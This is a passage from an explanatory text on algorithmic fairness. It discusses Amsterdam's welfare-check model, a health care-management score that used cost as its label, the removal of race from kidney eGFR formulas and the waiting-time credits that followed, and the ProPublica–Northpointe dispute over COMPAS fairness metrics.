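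Chance may account for some of the difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce a difference at least that large in about 15% of such pilots. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men, with the rate for women again 22% higher, the figure would be about 4%. Judging whether chance explains the difference therefore requires the number of false positives in each group as well as the total number of applications.

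A different mix of applicants is another candidate. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens to a fixed model when base rates change but people with the same true answer in the same group keep the same spread of features. They prove that each group's true and false positive rates stay as they were. The measure that Amsterdam chose has no such protection, since

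false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

In the city's test, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. To give both groups the same false positive share, the reweighted model therefore needed a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for the non-Dutch. If problem applications were equally rare in both groups during the pilot, the false positive share would also have been 1.3 times as high for the non-Dutch. Instead, it was higher for the Dutch. If 10% of Dutch applications deserved investigation, for example, base rates alone could explain this result only if more than 31% of non-Dutch applications did. A change in the applicant population could still explain it, but the applicants would probably have had to differ in more than their base rates.

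Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, because false positives far outnumbered false negatives. This fits the training data, in which problem cases were much more common than in ordinary applications. A low threshold explains the extra investigations well, but the nationality gap less well. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people in both groups, though not necessarily in the same proportion. Lighthouse finds the new bias harder to explain.

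The labels may also have distorted the measured gap. A flag counted as false only if a staff member decided that the application had not deserved investigation. If staff were quicker to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those applicants would have counted as wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants would have appeared to be the group harmed. A change of staff or instructions could therefore shift the measured gap even if the model behaved the same. A blind second review of a sample of files, with nationality removed, could have tested whether nationality influenced staff decisions.

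The data are also slightly uncertain. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model differed slightly from the published ones. Lighthouse found no sign of manipulation, and the conclusions stayed the same. The pilot shows that a balanced result in testing did not last into use, but it does not show that reweighting caused the change.

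### Should such a check exist?

Some critics objected to the project long before it had any results. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, the city dropped age and reduced the number of variables, and later praised the council's "valuable input" on an Open Research Amsterdam web page. By then the council had asked the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The arithmetic supports its concern, because if an agency flags 7% of applications and 3% of all applications are fraudulent, most of the people it flags have not committed fraud, even if it catches everyone who has. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that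 lead to debt.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting because equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The results for parents partly support him, since a correction aimed at nationality made things worse for a group that nobody was monitoring. But his main objection was that a city should not use records of past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits and have not applied.

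Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about the decision to stop because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. The city's executive had made a similar argument in the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to its auditors written after the pilot but before Groot Wassink announced his decision. The executive called a ban on algorithms undesirable and argued that a well-designed algorithm could be more objective than a caseworker.

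This argument is strong against anyone who thinks stopping the model made the process fair. It is weaker against the council, because Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the old process discriminated as well. She and other advocates wanted higher benefits, less paperwork and more trust. None of these requires choosing between a biased model and biased staff, and even a model with equal error rates would not have provided them. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), on a Dutch system that singled out students from racialised groups and vocational colleges for checks on their grants, calls for strict regulation of risk profiling.

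Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on the project, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. In a draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the Gemeente Amsterdam concedes that no one can fully prevent bias in human decisions and proposes a trial of random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion. The council's objection applies to random checks too, because they would subject some blameless people to scrutiny. But they would also show what investigators find among people whom neither a caseworker nor a model had flagged.

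### Does fairness carry over to other places and times?

Amsterdam's experience is a single case with an unknown cause, but other research gives reasons to expect corrections to fail when the population changes. Demographic parity is especially fragile. In Asiaee and Aryan's setting, the share of a group that a model flags is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

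If a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in each of two groups, and 20% of each group are ill, it flags 24% of both groups. If illness in one group then rises to 40%, the same model flags 38% of that group and still 24% of the other. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. Equal false discovery rates are also liable to become unequal.

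One proposed repair needs no new labels. It estimates the new base rates from the features of current cases, adjusts the scores and sets a new threshold for each group. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, it restored parity with little loss of accuracy. It depends on the assumption that only the base rates have changed, which an agency without fresh labels can hardly check. Separate thresholds by nationality would also raise legal questions for a welfare office.

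Researchers who use real records often simulate the change in population too. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights US census data and the COMPAS criminal-justice records so that the groups make up different proportions of the population, without retraining the model. One method it compares, Shifty, is supposed to return a model only when it can confirm that the model will be fair after such a shift. In some settings, it returned no model in up to five of ten runs. A welfare office may face a more severe change than this, because reweighting changes the sizes of the groups but keeps the people and labels within each group the same.

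In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology on patients from different hospitals. Their data included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. They found that models use signs of a patient's demographic group as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Correcting for these shortcuts closed the fairness gaps on data like those used in training, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better in new places. A developer who picks the model with the smallest fairness gap in local tests may therefore pick the wrong one for another hospital.

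Part of the difficulty is that different fairness methods are designed for different populations. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), also on medical images, notes that some methods are meant to work well for every group on data like the training set, while others are meant for settings where misleading correlations in the training data no longer hold. It proposes that an expert first draw a causal diagram of how the data arose and mark which influences are unfair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best in a population without those influences. This makes the intended population explicit, but that population may be hypothetical, so a developer cannot always collect a test set from it.

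A model that stays accurate in a new place may also not stay fair. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* reports on models that predict deaths among hospital patients in the United States. When researchers pooled hospitals by region, trained a model in one region and tested it in another, its ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, with a median difference of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. But missed-case rates for minority and majority patients still differed by a median of 4 percentage points, and by 6 points for models moved from the Midwest to the West and 8 points for those moved from the Northeast to the West. The margins of error around the two larger figures are wide and include zero. The review *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* found that most studies of diagnostic models that combine several kinds of data report only overall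 performance. Many hospitals therefore could not spot even a large gap from published results.

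## Two medical scores: changing the target and making good past losses

Amsterdam's developers changed how much each past case counted, but their model still predicted whether staff would find an application worth investigating. A developer can also change what the model predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The score ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients because it predicted medical costs instead of illness. Training the model to predict a different outcome removed most of the bias.

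### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

The score helps select patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the teaching hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45%.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The model did not use race. The bias arose in four steps:

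1. The developer wanted to find the patients who most needed care. No database records need directly, so the model learned to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, which insurers do record.
2. Illness leads to costs only if the patient gets treatment. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Black patients still cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis.
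3. From the previous year's insurance claims, the model learned to recognise patients who would cost less, whatever the reason.
4. The hospital ranked patients by predicted cost, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower spending, including poor transport, work and child care that make appointments difficult, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

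The score predicted cost well for both groups. Black patients in the top 5% went on to cost an average of $35,541, and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the usual validity checks would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity.

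### Why rebalancing would have missed the fault

Collecting more records from Black patients would have failed, as collecting more data did in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, because the new records would have contained the same low costs.

Reweighting might have done harm, because the score already favoured Black patients when judged by demographic parity. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so about 4.5% of them qualified in a given year, compared with about 2.8% of white patients. Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and despite their poorer access to care they cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540.

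Suppose the developer had labeled the most expensive 3% of patients positive, and that actual costs followed the same pattern as the scores. Kamiran and Calders's formula would give expensive Black patients a weight of about 0.67. Black patients' scores would then fall until roughly 3% of each group qualified, so fewer Black patients would get extra care even though they were the sicker group. Equal opportunity would not have exposed the fault either, because with this label it only compares the share of expensive patients the model finds in each group.

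### What a new label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, in the same way and again without race. Only the label differed. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
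|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets would have looked sensible. Switching to illness would make the hospital somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but it would almost double the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement was no substitute for changing the target. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, hardly more than the 18.3% expected from a random draw among patients with the same scores.

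The company that makes the score repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This change required no new training method or fairness constraint. It is dataset-level mitigation as defined here, and it is good evidence that correcting data can address the real problem. The 84% reduction was calculated from stored records and does not measure how many patients received more care.

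The study also estimates that, without the bias, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those who qualify automatically instead of 17.7%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that a real model would have to predict, and it never replaced a white patient with a sicker white one, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from a new label.

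### Is recorded illness a fair target?

Health records also depend on access to care. As in the postpartum depression example, a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate how ill people are if their illnesses haven't been diagnosed. Laboratory results can reveal untreated disease, but only in people who have been tested.

This objection is right, but it does not favour going back to cost. Spending depends on both diagnosis and treatment, so it is distorted by unequal treatment as well as unequal diagnosis. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in illness at equal scores was larger than the study found. A hospital could estimate what its records miss by screening a random sample of the people it serves. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) want developers to state clearly what they assume about unrecorded influences such as access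 to care.

Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from these programmes, but even a perfect measure of illness would not show whether they do. A better ranking also would not create more places or provide transport for patients who cannot get to a clinic.

Recent work suggests that cost labels are still common. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) reports that researchers often measure health by spending or number of visits, because true health is hard to measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the 2019 findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The company's national replication addresses much of that concern for its own product, but other products would need their own tests.

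Such tests may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tried a method called AEquity on the same three kinds of label and found that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one. Someone still has to think of a good label to include in the test.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of predictors also affects which patients such a score selects. Living far from a hospital, for instance, may predict low spending without predicting good health. Adding distance to a model of spending would then improve its spending forecasts but worsen its ranking of patients by need.

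### The race term in the kidney formula

The care-management score and the American formulas for kidney function both made Black patients look healthier than they were, although the score left race out and the formulas included it.

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a low number means poor function. Two widely used formulas multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159 or 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to 1999, and to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine, which held that Black people have more muscle.

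The multiplier mattered for transplants because a patient can start building up waiting time once the eGFR falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. With a multiplier of 1.159, a Black patient's reading reached 20 only when the same formula without the race term would have given 17.3. If her reading without the term fell by two points a year (an invented figure), she would start waiting 1.4 years later than a white patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. With a multiplier of 1.210, the delay would be 1.7 years.

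In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula that does not use race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for American transplants, banned race-based formulas for its purposes from July 27, 2022 (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). OPTN now describes the old practice as "a systemic underestimation of how sick some Black patients really were".

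Not everyone agrees on what should replace it. The studies behind the race term found higher creatinine in Black participants. If that difference holds among people with equally healthy kidneys, a formula without the term will make some Black patients look sicker than they are. Critics reply that those studies were too small to justify a correction for every Black patient, and that race is a poor stand-in for muscle mass. Another option is to measure a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, as well as creatinine.

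But a formula with more biological information may not make waiting times more equal. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) describes research in which Elaine Ku and colleagues compared how much waiting time patients could build up before starting dialysis. The new formula with creatinine alone reduced the racial difference most, while the one with both substances left a difference. Equal waiting time and accurate measurement of filtration are separate goals, and a formula chosen for one may do less well on the other. Ku said the results needed confirmation in other groups of patients. An editorial quoted in Medical Xpress' *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function* (2022) called the consequences of widespread use uncertain.

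A further proposal would change the target as well. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes research on counting a patient's waiting time for a transplant from when their predicted risk of kidney failure within two years reaches 25%. Two patients with the same eGFR may need dialysis at very different times, so the prediction also uses protein in the urine, a sign of how fast the disease is progressing.

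### Giving back the waiting time

The 2022 ban changed the calculation for people who joined the list afterwards. It did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started late because of the old formula. Two OPTN committees therefore proposed crediting them with the lost time.

From January 5, 2023, every kidney transplant programme had a year to search its waiting list for affected patients. For each one, the programme had to document that the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). OPTN then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. One patient, Craig Merritt, learned that he would get four years of credit and received a kidney a few days later, according to the American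 Kidney Fund.

Replacing a formula requires research on how formulas perform across a population, but compensating people for its past use requires proof of what the old formula did to a particular person on a particular date. Compensation also requires something that an institution can give back. Waiting time is unusually suitable because it is a number in a queue, which an institution can adjust. A new label for the care-management score changes who qualifies next year, but nobody can go back and provide a year of nursing to a patient who missed out because of the score in 2014.

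A study led by Rohan Khazanchi of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Boston Medical Center followed the credit until June 2025. HCPLive reports that 21,119 people received a credit. The median credit was 1.7 years, a substantial gain when the average wait is three to five years, and the credits totaled 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of these people had received a kidney by the end of the study, though some would have received one without the credit.

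The researchers compared the level and trend of transplant rates before and after January 2023. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, with an uncertainty range of 3.5 to 7.0, then declined by 0.10 a month. An earlier analysis by Lyden and colleagues supports the main result. It compared the 14 months before and after the policy, and found that transplants from deceased donors increased significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling for everyone, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates. So there is good evidence that the credit led to more transplants, but so far none that it reduced deaths among people still waiting.

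### Did other patients lose?

Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the queue moves others down. One objection to the credit is that it disadvantages other patients because of a mistake they did not make. L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University, who was not involved in the study, wrote in a commentary that the findings suggest no harm to people of other races.

The figures mostly support her but leave some doubt. HCPLive reports no significant change for other candidates, and the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a gain of 0.7. There were about 2.2 other candidates for each Black candidate. If all the additional transplants for Black candidates would otherwise have gone to other candidates, the other candidates' rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, which is outside that range. If only half would have, the rate would have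 fallen by about 1.2, which is within the range. The overall transplant rate also rose during the study, which could have hidden a small loss.

A better reply to the objection holds even if some patients lose out. If the old formula had not delayed Black patients, they would have been ahead of some of the others all along, so the credit takes away a position that other patients held only because of the error. This will be little comfort to someone who now waits longer, but it is a reason to correct the queue.

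Some may also object that the credit uses race to undo the effects of using race. Under the rules described by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, only candidates registered as Black or African American can qualify. This is because the old formula delayed only patients whom doctors had classified as Black. Classification can still go wrong, especially for people of mixed heritage. Poff reports that OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee wanted programmes to have a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race, and agreed that programmes should take care not to exclude people with more than one ethnic background.

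### Who did not get the credit

Only about a third of Black candidates received a credit. The totals in HCPLive work out to 37%, and Khazanchi put the share at less than one in three. A separate study reported by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credits.

Not all patients without a credit had lost waiting time, but some who had lost it could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 Black patients at one centre whom its researchers considered eligible for a credit. The centre obtained credits for 109 of them. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed, 26 had already received a kidney, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Patients without a credit were more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken when they were already on dialysis.

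Khazanchi gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a similar explanation. Some patients learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test to show. Others had tests years ago in another health system, and some transplant centres had more resources than others to look for them. Like a target based on recorded illness, the credit therefore works best for people who were already getting care. OPTN (2025) has since told programmes to document how they carry out the policy and to inform candidates of the result. Programmes had until September 11, 2026, to notify everyone who had joined the list since January 4, 2024.

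People who never reached the waiting list could not benefit. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says that the gains have flattened because the policy made up for past losses, and that getting onto the list remains the challenge. His explanation for the flattening is plausible because most patients received the credit at about the same time. But transplant rates among other candidates declined at the same monthly pace after the policy began, so the flattening may be partly unrelated to the credit.

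Patients have also filed at least ten lawsuits against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit organisation that administers the transplant network, according to *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024). UNOS has asked to be dismissed from one proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. The waiting-time credit avoided this dispute because a patient could qualify by showing what the formula had done, without having to show who was to blame.

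## The COMPAS dispute: who chooses the fairness metric

A better label improved the care-management score because most people agree that a programme for the sick should find sick patients. But people who agree on what to predict may still disagree about how to judge the errors. The best-known disagreement of this kind began in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A newsroom concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, and the company that made it denied this. Their figures were compatible because each side measured something different.

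### Two verdicts on the same scores

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, based its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. It did not publish the calculation, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Northpointe called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

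ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests in the following two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The first four rows below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the rest follow from them:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
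| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged: share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

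The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rearrested people whom the score did not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who were rearrested, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate.

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among defendants who were not later arrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were later arrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

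Northpointe relied on the last row, which shows that flagged people in both groups were rearrested at roughly the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this criterion predictive parity and confirms that COMPAS roughly satisfies it at the cutoff ProPublica used and at higher ones. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS also satisfies calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of a new arrest whatever their group.

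Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica mistakenly included too many people who were rearrested, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who were rearrested or only among people who were not. It has a larger effect on predictive values, the measure Northpointe prefers. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, correcting the rearrest rate lowers the share of flagged people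 who were rearrested from 61% to about 52%.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova shows that the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ. In a group of *N* defendants with base rate *p*, the score rightly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* people. If FPR is the false positive rate, it wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. So

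FPR × (1 − *p*) / [(1 − FNR) × *p*] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and therefore

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ, and it grows with the base rate. Here are two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
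| Rightly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | 233 | 140 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 233/500 = 47% | 140/700 = 20% |

The exception is a flag that is never wrong, which gives a false positive rate of zero in every group.

If a court wants equal false positive rates, another measure has to change. To lower the first group's rate to 20% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the score would have to miss 70% of the people with a new arrest instead of 30%. Chouldechova finds a similar effect in the Broward data, where the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28% to around 70%. She suggests that letting the predictive values differ may be better, at least in some cases, for example by setting a separate cutoff for each group. Even a small difference in PPV would allow a wide range of error rates.

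Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that does not depend on a cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within each group: among people with a score of 0.4, for instance, 40% have a new arrest.
- Balance for the negative class: people without a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
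- Balance for the positive class: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason is that the scores in a calibrated group must add up to the number of people with a new arrest. If those people have an average score of *y* and the others an average of *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to

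*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

This contains the same factor as Chouldechova's formula. Suppose *y* is 0.6 in both groups. People without a new arrest then have an average score of 0.40 in a group with a 50% base rate and 0.17 in a group with a 30% base rate. When base rates differ, *x* and *y* can both match across groups only if prediction is perfect, with *y* at 1 and *x* at 0. When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

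Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own risk estimates would not avoid it. Better information can still narrow every gap at once without closing them all, as the invented figures for Amsterdam showed.

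### An arrest is not an offence

All these calculations use a new arrest as the measure of reoffending, but police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. She warns that fairness tests based on arrest data may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often.

The two groups of 1,000 could reoffend at the same rate. Suppose 60% of each group reoffend, and police arrest five out of six reoffenders in the first group but only half in the second. The recorded base rates would then be 50% and 30%, as in the table. A score calibrated to arrests would average 50% in the first group and 30% in the second, although their members are equally likely to reoffend.

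ProPublica's measure has the same weakness as Northpointe's. Its false positives are people with no new arrest, and some of them may have committed crimes that nobody detected. If such crimes are more common among white defendants, the real racial gap in errors could differ from the published one.

### What each side asks a court to value

Even if the arrest data are accurate, the choice of metric still depends on which people a court thinks should have an equal claim. Calibration compares people with the same score, while equal error rates compare people who later behave the same way.

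Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with that score differently according to their group. Calibration, which is also an established standard in educational and psychological testing, removes that reason. A court that gives up calibration to equalise error rates may have to use different cutoffs for different groups, and so detain some people while releasing others who are more likely to reoffend.

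But a calibrated score can still be crude, and predictive parity alone is a very weak requirement. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, prove that it puts no limit on how differently a model treats two groups. In an extreme example, a model ignores all evidence about individuals and randomly flags 99% of one group and 1% of the other. If half of each group will reoffend, half of the flagged people in each group will reoffend, so the model satisfies predictive parity.

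The argument for equal error rates is that a Black defendant who would not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of detention than a white defendant who would not reoffend. Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal false positive rates under a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag meant 100 extra days in jail, ProPublica's rates would imply an average of 21 more days for Black defendants with no new arrest than for white defendants with no new arrest.

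Error rates also have a weakness, because they depend on which people are in the data. In the group with a base rate of 50%, the score wrongly flags 233 of the 500 people without a new arrest. Suppose that police now book 500 more people from this group for trivial offences, and that all of them get low scores and none is arrested again. The false positive rate falls from 47% to 23%, although the police have treated the group worse and the same 233 people are still wrongly flagged.

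The right choice also depends on whether the people flagged are penalised or given support. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative in criminal justice costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Any such estimate includes a judgement about how to weigh a crime against the needless detention of an innocent person. Amsterdam's officials made such a judgement when they decided that needless investigations should burden every group equally.

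There is a strong case for looking at a pretrial score's error rates, because detention seriously harms someone who would not have reoffended. Calibration is still worth having, since a judge who cannot rely on a score's meaning may use it unevenly. A court could keep the score calibrated and reduce the harm of wrong flags for everyone by responding to flags with something milder than jail. The theorems do not cover this option because they assume a fixed response.

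*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) examines a different conflict, between equal results for groups and similar treatment for similar individuals. Binns argues that such conflicts often come from unstated moral and empirical assumptions about a particular decision, and that organisations should be able to justify the measure they choose. Stating these assumptions would let the public challenge them, though the COMPAS metrics would remain incompatible.

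### How far to trust the record

One of those assumptions is about how well the data reflect reality. The choice is again between the two positions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. One can either trust the record ("what you see is what you get") or set aside recorded differences between groups ("we're all equal").

People can hold the second view for two reasons. They may believe the groups really are alike, or they may accept that the groups differ but think a decision should ignore differences caused by circumstances outside people's control. A college, for example, might disregard the effect of bad schools on applicants' grades because it wants admissions to reduce inequality. The mathematics is the same for both reasons, but evidence about ability could refute only the first.

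Yeom and Tschantz connect the assumptions to metrics through what they call disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap in a model's predictions is larger than the gap in the real trait. If the groups are equal, any gap in predictions is amplification, so the fitting test is demographic parity. If the record is accurate, the fitting test is equalized odds. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in the share flagged equals

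(true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in base rates

and this can never exceed the difference in base rates.

COMPAS fails whether or not arrests accurately measure reoffending. In the Broward data, the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, but the shares of people flagged at ProPublica's cutoff differ by 24. So even if arrests were a perfect measure, the score doubled the gap. Northpointe's defense that the score satisfies predictive parity does not address this, because predictive parity doesn't limit how much a score can widen the gap.

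Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so they also propose a test for situations in between. It requires an estimate of how biased the record is, which can be adjusted. In criminal justice, this estimate might come from surveys about offences the police never learned of, though people may not answer honestly.

### Metrics that preserve inequality

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would always satisfy it, because such a metric accepts whatever inequality the labels contain. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are all bias preserving. Metrics that such a model might fail, including demographic parity, are "bias transforming".

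By this test, ProPublica and Northpointe chose the same kind of metric. A tool that predicted every arrest correctly would have no false positives or false negatives and would be perfectly calibrated, so it would satisfy both. It would also flag 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones, even if the whole difference came from heavier policing. Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, so it would settle the dispute over errors, but it would not resolve whether heavier policing caused the difference in arrests.

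Formal equality means treating people alike from now on, while substantive equality also requires action against the effects of past disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, and that some of the tests courts use for indirect discrimination resemble demographic parity. A gap between groups can still be lawful if the institution justifies it. They therefore favour metrics that require people to state which differences may count, for example by comparing hiring rates among applicants with the same qualifications. They think an institution that relies on a bias-preserving metric where discrimination is already established may give claimants evidence against it.

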